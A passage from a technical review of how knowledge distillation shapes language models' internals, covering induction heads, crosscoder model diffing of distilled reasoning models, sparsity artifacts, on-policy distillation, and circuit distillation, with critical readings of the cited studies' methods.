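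The temperature may have exaggerated the harm in this experiment. The researchers set it to 2, and their formula uses it to soften the teacher's probabilities but not the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the right successor a probability of 0.98 and divides the rest equally among the other 63 tokens. A temperature of 2 lowers the target for the right successor to 0.47, or 0.73 after averaging with the correct label. If their code follows the formula, most of the probability on wrong tokens in this example comes from the temperature, not the teacher's mistakes. The 1-billion-parameter students were trained at a temperature of 1, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

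The bigram model also shows why better probabilities can matter more over several attempts. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which are right 60% and 40% of the time. A model that always gives the first answer succeeds 60% of the time, no matter how many attempts it gets. A model that picks either answer with equal probability on each attempt succeeds 50% of the time with one attempt, 75% with two and 94% with four.

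Two further experiments tested parts of this explanation in the larger models. In one, the student ignored the teacher at the 15% of positions where the teacher's probabilities had the lowest entropy, and learned only from the correct token there. This narrowed the gap on long texts and contradictory passages, and the benchmark average barely changed (34.0 instead of 34.1). Extending the rule to 30% of positions helped on only one of the tests. These results are decent evidence that soft targets are harmful where the next token is nearly certain. They are weaker evidence about induction heads, because many such positions, such as the ends of common words, involve no copying from the prompt.

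In the other experiment, the student was trained on only one token sampled from the teacher's distribution at each position. It still beat ordinary pretraining, so some of the teacher's benefit doesn't depend on soft targets. Students trained on at least 128 sampled tokens per position did better. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the teacher filters out unusual tokens in the original text. A student trained on single samples would be a useful extra control in interpretability studies, because it learns from the same teacher but not from full distributions.

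### Copying behaviour and copying heads

Neither the large models nor the small transformers provide direct evidence about attention heads. Goyal and colleagues' "induction head accuracy" is how often the whole model predicts the right token after a trigger. Aoyama and colleagues call this associative recall and measure it separately from the heads, scoring each head on how much it attends to the right token and how much it raises that token's logit. In an example they plot, all these measures changed abruptly at around the same time, but recall accuracy rose slightly later than the head scores. A model can therefore have induction heads before it reliably gives the copied token as its top prediction.

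The timing of induction head formation is another reason for caution. Earlier studies cited by Aoyama and colleagues found that these heads form within the first 64 million to 3 billion tokens of pretraining. If distillation only delayed them, the student should have caught up long before a trillion tokens. A lasting deficit would require weaker heads at the end of training, or a problem in another part of the network that uses what they copy.

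*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) shows that differences in head scores need not match differences in behaviour. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, all without a teacher. Some trained on natural text alone, while others also saw short random sequences followed by a copy, in the same or the reverse order. Models of the same size used the same amount of compute. At the two smaller sizes, the best variant trained with copied sequences had slightly more heads with positive induction scores than the model trained on natural text alone (5 against 3, and 8 against 7), but it was no better at learning from examples in the prompt.

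At 1 billion parameters, however, the natural-text model had more such heads (12) than the best variant (6). Sabry and Belz's summary that the copied sequences reliably increase induction activity is therefore too strong. The natural-text model was also better at simple tasks such as choosing or capitalizing a word.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the head with the highest induction score in each layer. This lowered the 1-billion-parameter natural-text model's score on the simple tasks by 19.5%, and the other models' scores by 8.7% to 14.5%. Removing the same number of random heads lowered no score by more than 4%. They conclude that training on copied sequences left the models with more backup heads. The ablations are noisy at the smallest size, where removing random heads raised the natural-text model's score by 17%. The copied sequences also replaced some natural text, and the models trained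 on them were worse at predicting ordinary text.

A low head score doesn't prove that a model can't copy, either. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model whose training penalized the usual induction pattern of attention, but which still learned to copy by reading the information from a neighbouring position. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) gave models a separate output component that can point to an earlier token. These models retrieved information from long texts better than ordinary models, yet relied on fewer induction heads.

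Goyal and colleagues' results could therefore arise because their student has fewer induction heads, because the same heads have weaker effects, or because copying is spread over many heads that each matter less. The last of these would make the mechanism harder to trace. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to score every head in the student and the control on repeated random tokens, then ablate the highest-scoring heads in each.

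Even if the student's induction heads are weaker, that wouldn't make the student simpler. Suppose the control gives "Tarn" a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.70. The student still needs one head to record the previous token and another to find and copy the next one. A complete explanation also has to cover whatever raises the probability of the wrong names. Where many tokens are plausible, the student reproduces their probabilities more accurately than the control does, so there may be more to explain in those cases too. The bigram analysis predicts a different balance between memory and copying, but it doesn't show whether either takes fewer components.

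### Distilled models with published autoencoders

Google's Gemma 2 models might seem to offer a ready-made comparison of features. According to the technical report, *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), the two smaller models learned from a larger model's probabilities and the largest one trained without a teacher. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for all three:

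| Model | Teacher | Training tokens | Layers | Width | Layers with SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Yes | 2 trillion | 26 | 2,304 | All |
| 9B | Yes | 8 trillion | 42 | 3,584 | All |
| 27B | No | 13 trillion | 46 | 4,608 | 3 |

Each model has an SAE with about 131,000 dictionary entries, trained on 8 billion tokens, at a layer just short of halfway through the network (layer 12, 20 or 22). These SAEs match well in those respects, but they have 57 entries per dimension in the 2B model and 28 in the 27B model. The language models also differ in size, depth and amount of training text, and description scores can rise with size even in models with random weights. If the 27B model's features scored differently, we couldn't tell whether the missing teacher was the reason.

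Newer releases don't solve this problem. Goyal and colleagues report that Google also used distillation to pretrain Gemma 3, and that Meta did so for the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes that Google's second set of SAEs and transcoders covers every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If all of these models were distilled, the set includes no undistilled model for comparison. No one seems to have published an SAE comparison of distilled and undistilled language models that are otherwise alike. Anyone who studies the 2B or 9B Gemma 2 model is studying a distilled network, so some of their findings may be specific to distillation.

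Google did train suitable pairs for its own tests. A 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks without a teacher and 67.7 with a 7B teacher. Such a large gap would be a serious confound in a comparison of features. Perplexities from the same report show how hard it would be to remove by changing the size of the control:

| Model size | Without a teacher | With a 7B teacher |
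|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

The distilled 400-million-parameter model performed like an undistilled model two and a half times its size, so a control that performed equally well would have to be much larger.

Weaker teachers may make it possible to compare distilled and undistilled models that perform about equally well. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. The control had no teacher but used the same random seed and the same text in the same order, so only the teacher's signal differed. One student had a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 80 billion tokens, with a weight of 0.2 on that teacher. Its perplexity on held-out text from the same source was only 0.1% lower than the control's. This pair is nearly matched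 on size, data and performance, though such a low weight might change the student's internals very little.

Lu and Liu also tried a teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student, differing only in its random seed. With a weight of 0.4, this teacher improved the student's perplexity by 1.0% on the training source and 3.5% on other kinds of text. They measured performance, not internal structure, but their design is close to what a study of features or circuits would need. Scoring the attention heads in either pair on repeated random tokens would take little compute and would be a first test of whether a teacher weakens induction heads.

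## What changes inside a model that learns reasoning from a teacher

Developers also distil into models that have already finished pretraining, often to teach them to reason. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers, often rechecking earlier ones. Developers usually teach a small model to do this by training it on solutions that a stronger reasoning model wrote. DeepSeek, for example, made small reasoning models by training open models on about 800,000 samples from its large model R1. A student trained this way learns only from the teacher's text, whereas in on-policy distillation the student writes the solutions and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them.

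The natural control is the same model before distillation, or after a different kind of further training. Studies with these controls can show which features distillation adds and how easy they are to label, but not whether the student is easier to interpret than a network trained from scratch, because the student had most of its features before distillation.

### One dictionary for two models

If a researcher trains a separate SAE on each model, nothing links an entry in one dictionary to an entry in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoid this problem with a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both models:

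1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations at matching layers, $\mathbf{a}_B$ for the base model and $\mathbf{a}_S$ for the student.
2. Combine them into one list of feature activations, $\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_B\mathbf{a}_B+W_S\mathbf{a}_S+\mathbf{b})$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero.
3. Reconstruct each model's activations from this list. Feature $i$ has one activation, $f_i$, but a separate direction in each model, $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^S$.

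Training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps the list sparse:

$$\|\mathbf{a}_B-\hat{\mathbf{a}}_B\|^2+\|\mathbf{a}_S-\hat{\mathbf{a}}_S\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^S\|\right)$$

If only the student uses a feature, the penalty pushes the length of the base model's direction for that feature towards zero. Researchers therefore divide the length of the student's direction by the sum of the two lengths. A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 suggests that the feature is specific to the student.

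Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a million features. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of these were not immediately interpretable. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the features exclusive to one model also tended to be more polysemantic and active on more of the text.

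### False differences

Some of these exclusive features are errors of the method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive.

One is shrinkage, in which the penalty lowers a feature's best-fitting contribution to each model's activations by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if the contribution is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and an active feature contributes 2 to the student's activations and 0.4 to the base model's. The crosscoder learns contributions of 1.5 and 0, so the feature looks exclusive to the student although the base model also has it.

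The other is decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept as one feature with a direction of length 1 in each model, or as two exclusive features, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training does not favor the shared feature.

To find such errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly exclusive direction explained the other model's activations. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, and most of the 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model were not. A crosscoder variant called BatchTopK largely avoided both errors. It limits the average number of active features per token instead of penalizing length, so splitting a concept into two features uses up more of that limit. In the original crosscoder, the features most affected by the errors were also the least interpretable, which may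 partly explain why exclusive features look so hard to read.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes another remedy, reserving part of the dictionary for each model. However, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* that many features in these reserved parts still correspond to concepts the models share. Minder and colleagues add that even their improved crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs.

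### Reasoning features in DeepSeek's students

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on three of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and on the Qwen models they came from. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and covered a layer halfway through the network. The training text was half reasoning by R1 and half general text.

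The base model and the student shared most features. Among the 100 features most specific to the student, some were active at expressions of doubt about the reasoning, often at the word "wait", and others where a calculation was being checked. But some of the features most specific to the base model were also active in reasoning passages. Baek and Tegmark think these base-model features only detect words such as "wait", partly because changing them didn't make the base model correct itself more.

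They then ablated features that were often active on words such as "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively". The logits of these words fell sharply in the student and hardly changed in the base model. Some of this contrast arises because they kept only features with a longer direction in the student, so ablation removes more from the student's activations than from the base model's. They report no comparison with randomly chosen features.

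Adding a single feature's direction to the student's activations could change how long it reasoned. Adding one feature led the student to answer "What is 5-1?" by trying coins, a number line and counting on fingers, and it twice got 1 instead of 4. Adding another led it to continue a number sequence with much less checking than before. These examples are good evidence that single directions influence the student's style, but Baek and Tegmark don't report how steering affects accuracy across many questions.

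They also tested whether distillation makes representations more orderly. If a model represents gender consistently, the step from "man" to "woman" should match the step from "king" to "queen", so that the four activations form a parallelogram. If $\mathbf{m}$, $\mathbf{w}$, $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are the activations for these four words, Baek and Tegmark's measure of the mismatch is

$$\frac{\|(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{m})-(\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{k})\|}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{m}\|^2+\|\mathbf{w}\|^2+\|\mathbf{k}\|^2+\|\mathbf{q}\|^2}},$$

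which is zero for a perfect parallelogram. At 1.5 billion parameters, the base model generally did better. At 14 billion, the student did better on every type of relation tested. The largest student also had the highest average share of decoder length, which Baek and Tegmark see as a sign that larger students have more features of their own.

Both trends depend heavily on the 14-billion-parameter pair. DeepSeek built that pair's student from a general Qwen model but built the two smaller students from Qwen versions specialized in mathematics, so size may not be the cause. The crosscoders also used the length penalty that produces false differences, so the number of student-specific features is uncertain.

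### Reinforcement learning on the same base

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, directly compare learning from a teacher's solutions with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for correct final answers. They trained two copies of the same base model on mathematics problems from one set of 47,000. One copy learned from correct solutions by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other learned by reinforcement learning. They did this with two Qwen base models and repeated the feature analysis with a Llama model.

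In the crosscoders, the distilled copies had many features with a share above 0.8, including some close to 1. Many base-model features also seemed to disappear. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern.

The distilled models also lost some general ability. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 26.0% to 68.4% after distillation and to 77.0% after reinforcement learning. On elementary science questions, distillation lowered its accuracy from 78.5% to 51.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.5%.

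This is the best available evidence that learning from a teacher's solutions changes more features than reinforcement learning does. But the teacher may not be the cause, because the distilled copies trained at a learning rate 50 times higher, which could change their features more regardless of the training signal. These crosscoders also used the length penalty, so if distillation changes the strength of shared features more than reinforcement learning does, shrinkage would make more of those features falsely appear to differ between models.

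Shi and colleagues also report that the features most specific to the distilled model emerged early and stayed the same, while those most specific to the reinforcement-learning model kept changing. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint. They warn that the same feature number may refer to different features in separate crosscoders, and they don't explain how they matched features between checkpoints.

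They then looked for a small set of features behind the benefits of reinforcement learning. Using questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, they found 50 features in one Qwen model and 16 in the other that were more active on every task after training. On one science test, strengthening these features corrected 36% of one base model's wrong answers and 12.5% of the other's. The test's questions have four options, so random guessing would correct 25%. On a test with two options per question, strengthening the features corrected 28% and 33%, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Without a control using random features, this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates its benefits in a few features.

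### On-policy distillation and the teacher's features

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026), Yu, Ye and colleagues used BatchTopK crosscoders to test whether on-policy distillation gives a student its teacher's features. The student was DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they distilled from three teachers. For each teacher, one crosscoder covered the original student, the distilled student and the teacher. They counted a model as dominating a feature if that model's direction made up more than half of the total length of the feature's three directions, after correcting for the models' different widths.

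| Teacher | Features the teacher dominates | Features the distilled student dominates | Common features whose frequency changed by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 0 | 0 | 98.2% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 42 | 0 | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 30 | 0 | 99.4% |

Distillation didn't increase the student's share of the features that the two larger teachers dominated. The student accounted for 0.19 of those features' total length both before and after distillation.

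The last column required a new method because a crosscoder produces only one activation per feature for all three models. Yu and colleagues fed the activations of one version of the student into both student inputs, then repeated this with the other version, keeping the teacher's input fixed. Any difference in which features are active must therefore come from the student. About one in ten of the active features on a token changed, but most features were still active about as often overall.

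Some features did move almost all the way to the teacher's level. With the JustRL teacher, a feature for "wait" was active 35% less often after distillation, and 34% less often in the teacher than in the original student. A feature for "so" and "therefore" fell by 35%, compared with 36% in the teacher, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" rose by 42%, compared with 52%. Features for words like these, which appear where the model decides what to do next, made up 0.4% of all features but 12% of the 50 that changed most with JustRL. They made up 4% of the 50 with the Skywork teacher and none with the third teacher.

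These results support Yu and colleagues' view that on-policy distillation mainly changes how often the student uses features it already has. However, the student had already learned to reason from R1's solutions, so it may have had most of the relevant features. The third teacher also barely changed the student's predictions, so the absence of new features in that case is unsurprising. The JustRL setting also provides evidence about reinforcement learning, because its teacher is the original student after reinforcement learning, and that teacher dominated no features either.

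### What warm-up training changes

Developers often train the student on some of the teacher's solutions before starting on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues tested this warm-up on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not learned from R1. The teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, had an average accuracy of 36.3% on three mathematics competitions. The student's average accuracy rose from 9.7% to 17.6% with on-policy distillation alone and to 22.0% with the warm-up first.

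The warm-up added no features specific to the student, and the number specific to the teacher stayed about the same (24 before and 25 after). It changed how often shared features were active in the same direction as on-policy distillation did, but by about half as much on average. It also made changes that on-policy distillation alone didn't, mainly to features for conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation.

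To test whether these changes matter, Yu and colleagues added them to the activations of a student that had skipped the warm-up. Its accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had the warm-up. Adding the same changes to shuffled features lowered accuracy to 15.9%. The size of the 2.7-point gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 6.0, but the shuffled control makes this result much more convincing than the interventions by Shi and colleagues.

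The two studies seem to disagree about whether training on a teacher's solutions adds features. Yu and colleagues point out that their warm-up used solutions from the same teacher that later gave feedback, while Shi and colleagues' students learned from a separate, much stronger model. The type of crosscoder could also explain the difference, and running Shi and colleagues' models through a BatchTopK crosscoder would show how many of the new features remain.

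### Where the weights change

In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for the new behaviour in the student's weights. They froze the student and trained a low-rank update for each weight matrix. Each update can change its matrix's output in only 16 directions.

The teachers were mixtures of a reasoning model and a model that answers briefly, made by averaging their weights in different proportions. At a certain point, the mixture almost stopped writing out its thinking. The experiments used three pairs of teacher models and three small students, with students trained on solutions from six mixtures. Students whose teachers still wrote out their thinking shared between five and eight of the 16 directions in a typical matrix. These shared directions contained 47–72% of the update, measured by its squared size. Students whose teachers had almost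 stopped writing out their thinking made little use of these directions.

Removing the region from students of the pure reasoning models eliminated nearly all words such as "wait" and "hmm". The table gives the average share of these words that remained, along with the results of removing other parts of the update:

| Part removed | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared region | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
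| Strongest directions | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Random directions within the update | 29% | 4% | 24% |
| Directions outside the region | 68% | 51% | 118% |

In pair B, removing random directions worked almost as well, so the region isn't special there. Kim and colleagues conclude that the region is clearly more important than the strongest directions only in pair A and for one student in pair C. Removing about half of what a student learned could easily turn off the new behaviour wherever it is stored.

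The region also extends through the whole network, containing 35–66% of the update in the first third of the layers and 55–76% in the last third. In the Llama student, which has 16 layers with seven trained matrices each, it totals roughly 740 to 850 directions. The behaviour is therefore spread across all the matrices, with few directions in each.

The region is also not enough for useful reasoning. When Kim and colleagues added it at double strength to students that answered briefly, words of hesitation returned, but the share of answers the students finished fell from 78–96% to 0–23%. Training on the long solutions had also lowered the students' average accuracy in mathematics from 26.9% to 13.9%, and removing the region raised it to 24.7%. Kim and colleagues seem to have located a habit of writing long, hesitant solutions, not an ability to solve problems. The hesitation is also difficult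 to separate from the length, because in two of the three pairs the teacher's solutions became much shorter just as it stopped thinking.

### A few features for hesitation, many for accuracy

The hesitation in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student is easier to trace to labelled features. Hu and colleagues kept the base model's MLP layers, added a sparse transcoder beside each one, and trained the transcoders to reproduce what distillation had changed. Every feature therefore represents part of that change, so there is no need to compare decoder lengths. In AutoInterp tests on their strongest activations, the features scored 0.82–0.84, slightly above the 0.80 for ordinary neurons.

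Two groups of features, together 2.5% of all features, accounted for most of the hesitation. One group of 4,812 features raises the probability of "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and the other group of 811 responds to formatting at fixed positions in the prompt. Removing both groups lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth.

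The drop in "wait" is unsurprising, because most of the features were chosen for promoting such words. The stable accuracy suggests that much of the hesitation wasn't helping. In one case, the model had just reached the correct answer when it wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues found no added features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty about it. The hesitation features relied mainly on what the base model already represented, though the base model may have done some checking itself.

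The improvement in accuracy was less concentrated. Hu and colleagues had a language model sort the features into three classes and then removed each class in turn. These are the average effects on the four tests, starting from an accuracy of 55.2% and a length of 7,216 tokens:

| Class removed | Features | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behaviour | 16,200 | −2.9 points | −4,422 tokens |
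| Mathematics, science and code | 64,500 | −1.7 points | −1,186 tokens |
| General language | 84,700 | −2.7 points | −2,240 tokens |

Features with obvious labels such as "expresses doubt" have by far the largest effect on length, but general language features matter almost as much for accuracy. Distillation therefore seems to concentrate the most visible new habit in a small, easily labelled share of the features and to spread the improvement in problem-solving across many ordinary-looking ones. Even the small share contains thousands of features, and the analysis leaves out changes to attention. All these experiments used the student's attention layers, which produced little sign of reasoning without the added features. The experiments don't show whether the added features would work without those layers.

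Hu and colleagues built the same kind of transcoders for QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, but they didn't sort the transcoders' features into classes. Sorting the features of both of Shi and colleagues' trained copies would show whether reinforcement learning produces the same division into classes when the base model is the same.

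## Training a student to copy the teacher's mechanisms

Finding the features behind a student's hesitation explains the student, but the explanation would be more useful if it also held for the teacher, which is usually larger and harder to study. A researcher could then distil a large model into a small one, work out how the small one does a task, and apply the findings to the large one. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out that people already distil opaque models into simpler ones for this reason, for example to understand medical diagnoses.

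For this to work, the student and teacher have to reach their answers in the same way. *sparse mlp distillation*, a LessWrong post about a sparse replacement for one layer of a language model, assumes that networks with the same input-output behaviour probably use the same features. But ordinary distillation often doesn't give the student the same behaviour as its teacher, and even a student that matches its teacher on the training data can use a different mechanism.

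### Students that could match their teacher but don't

Stanton and colleagues measured agreement, the share of images for which student and teacher choose the same class. They mostly used students with the teacher's architecture and trained them without labels, so a student could have matched its teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. When they distilled a small network using hundreds of thousands of images of handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images.

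With a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training data. The extra images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. Without them, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is only possible if the two sometimes disagree.

Some of the agreement between student and teacher would occur without distillation, because any two accurate networks agree on the images they both get right. Stanton and colleagues found that students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) reports that on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained on labels agreed with a ResNet-34 teacher on 76.8% of images, and a distilled ResNet-18 agreed on 81.2%. In one experiment in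 *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), distillation reduced disagreement by at most 0.2 percentage points compared with a control. The reduction was 6 points when the teacher had trained on randomly altered images, which left it with more errors on its training data. When a teacher fits its training data almost perfectly, its outputs are nearly the same as the labels, so they give the student little extra to learn.

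Stanton and colleagues mainly blame the training process for the poor match between students and teachers. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. They also started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students with up to 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture still matched the teacher poorly, but at 37.5% agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting from the same random weights as the teacher did not affect agreement. Inheriting trained weights can therefore make a student match its teacher much more closely than soft targets alone do. This is consistent with the recognizable attention heads in DistilGPT2, which were probably inherited from GPT-2.

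A student's good performance is weak evidence that it follows its teacher closely. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distilled students' responses resemble the teacher's more than fine-tuned models' responses do, but that this resemblance is only weakly related to how well the students perform.

### Simple cues and inherited invariances

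Two networks can agree perfectly on ordinary data while using different information. If every cow in a dataset stands on grass, a network that detects cows and one that detects grass give the same answers. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, therefore define a mechanism by how a network's output responds to changes in the data. A network relies on a set of properties if its output stays the same whenever those properties stay fixed and all the others vary. A student is a good stand-in for its teacher if both respond to such changes in the same way.

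One experiment used images that contain up to three cues to the class: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a picture of clothing, and a box of random pixels whose position indicates the class. When the box was in both the teacher's and the student's data, the student learned to use it and largely ignored the pictures. But the teacher had the same preference, so this doesn't show that distillation changed the mechanism. Stronger evidence is that a student could learn to use the clothing picture when its teacher had never seen that cue. The teacher recognized the box, and the student learned from the teacher's answers which clothing went with which box.

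A cleaner experiment used strings of bits. The teacher had learned only a hard rule, but the student's training data could also contain an easy cue to the same answer. The student never learned the hard rule when every example contained the cue, but it eventually did when some examples lacked it, though more slowly the rarer those examples were. So if the goal is for a student to share its teacher's mechanism, its training data should include examples in which easy cues fail.

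Wu and colleagues also tried two stronger forms of distillation. Matching how the teacher's output responds to small changes in the input helped students learn the hard rule faster. Contrastive distillation brought the students' outputs closest to the teacher's on the image data, but accuracy was around 40% lower within the training time allowed. The researchers warn against generalizing from these datasets. Their definition of a mechanism doesn't cover how a network computes its output, so two networks with completely different circuits can have the same mechanism in this sense.

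Ordinary distillation does pass on some of a teacher's responses to changed data. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher on images with randomly altered colours, then distilled it into a ResNet-18 using only normal colours. They measured how often each network gave the same answer before and after a colour change:

| Network | Same answer after a colour change |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.5% |
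| Student trained on labels | 71.3% |
| Student matching the teacher's outputs | 82.1% |

The student closed about half the gap without seeing any altered images. Students whose teacher had not had the colour training did much worse, so the effect came from what this teacher had learned.

Students also inherit their teacher's weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues altered images to fool the teacher and kept the ones that worked. These images fooled a student trained on labels 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48–52% of the time. In another experiment, a teacher that classified faces by gender was more accurate than the student overall but worse on one racial group. The student's training data were chosen to make it roughly fair. Distillation raised its overall accuracy but helped less on that group, which made it less fair.

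The type of network matters too. When the teacher was a vision transformer and the student was a convolutional network, the altered images fooled distilled students about as often as students trained on labels. A researcher studying the student would therefore learn something about the teacher's tendencies, but couldn't assume that any particular tendency had carried over.

### Aligning the student with a known circuit

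A more direct approach is to train parts of the student to behave like parts of the teacher. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, did this with Llama 3 models, using a teacher with 8 billion parameters and students with 1 and 3 billion. In their main task, entity tracking, the model reads where several objects are and has to complete a sentence such as "Box C contains the". The method has four steps:

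1. Find the attention heads that do the task. The researchers used path patching, which replaces a head's output along one path through the network with its output on a scrambled prompt. The more this lowers the probability of the right answer, the more important the head is.
2. Match each of the student's circuit heads to a teacher head by ablating heads one at a time and comparing the effects on performance.
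3. Add a loss that makes matched heads represent prompts in similar ways.
4. Train only the student's circuit heads, 11–15% of all its heads, and freeze everything else.

The similarity loss uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of prompts, the researchers record a head's output at the last token and compute the inner product for every pair of prompts. This produces a table $K$ for the student head and a table $L$ for the teacher head. After centring both tables,

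$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}}, \qquad \text{total loss}=\text{task loss}+\lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}(1-\mathrm{CKA}),$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. CKA is 1 if both heads treat the same prompts as similar, even if their outputs have different sizes or directions.

The matching step is the weakest part. Two heads can be equally important and do different jobs, such as finding the right box and fetching its contents. The published formula also has a problem. It measures the effect of ablating a head in either model from the student's starting performance $P_s$. If $P_s'$ and $P_t'$ are the performances of the student and teacher after ablation, the distance between two heads is

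$$|(P_s-P_s')-(P_s-P_t')|=|P_t'-P_s'|.$$

The starting performance cancels out, so the formula matches heads whose removal leaves the two models performing equally well, rather than heads whose removal does equal damage. The 1-billion-parameter student starts at an accuracy of 0.68 and the teacher at 0.85, so a student head whose removal lowers accuracy by 3 points would match a teacher head whose removal lowers it by 20. If no teacher head's removal lowered accuracy by more than 17 points, every student head whose removal does harm would match the same teacher head. The reported results require several different matches, so the code may not follow the formula exactly.

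These are the accuracies for the 1-billion-parameter student, with the whole model and with all heads outside the circuit ablated:

| Training | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Soft targets, all parameters | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Answers only, circuit heads | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Answers and randomly matched heads | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.74 | 0.71 |
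| Answers and matched heads | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Matching heads worked better than matching whole layers, and matching heads at random did serious harm. But for the smaller student, matching heads beat ordinary soft targets by only one point, and Wadhwa and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. Two tables in the paper also give scores that differ by a point for some of the same models. The 3-billion-parameter student gained more, scoring 0.82 with matched heads and 0.78 with soft targets. On a second task, which asks what characters in a story believe, the smaller student scored 0.64 with matched heads and 0.61 with soft targets.

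The second column matters more for interpretability. Soft targets improved the whole model by 8 points but the circuit by only 1, so most of the improvement depended on heads outside the circuit. A researcher who studied only the known circuit would have missed most of the improvement. With matched heads, the circuit alone came within 4 points of the whole model, but training the same heads on answers alone left the same gap. The improvement stayed in the known circuit mainly because the researchers froze everything else, which doesn't require a similarity loss.

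### Did the mechanism move?

Wadhwa and colleagues tested this on prompts that the 1-billion-parameter student hadn't seen in training:

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | Matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of matched pairs | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation with the teacher's path-patching scores | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Circuit heads among the 20 most important | 20 | 16 | 18 |

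The loss directly rewards CKA, so the rise in CKA shows that the training worked as intended. The rise was specific to the matched heads, since CKA between the same student heads and unmatched heads in the teacher's circuit stayed at 0.30–0.35. But networks with similar representations can still give different answers. In Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiment, student and teacher had a CKA of about 0.9 in each part of the network but disagreed on 23% of test images.

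The attention result is better evidence, because the loss doesn't include attention patterns. In the teacher, "value fetcher" heads attend from the last token to the object in the right box, and the matched student heads did this more strongly after training. The result covers only three pairs of heads, which the researchers chose because both heads in each pair were strong value fetchers.

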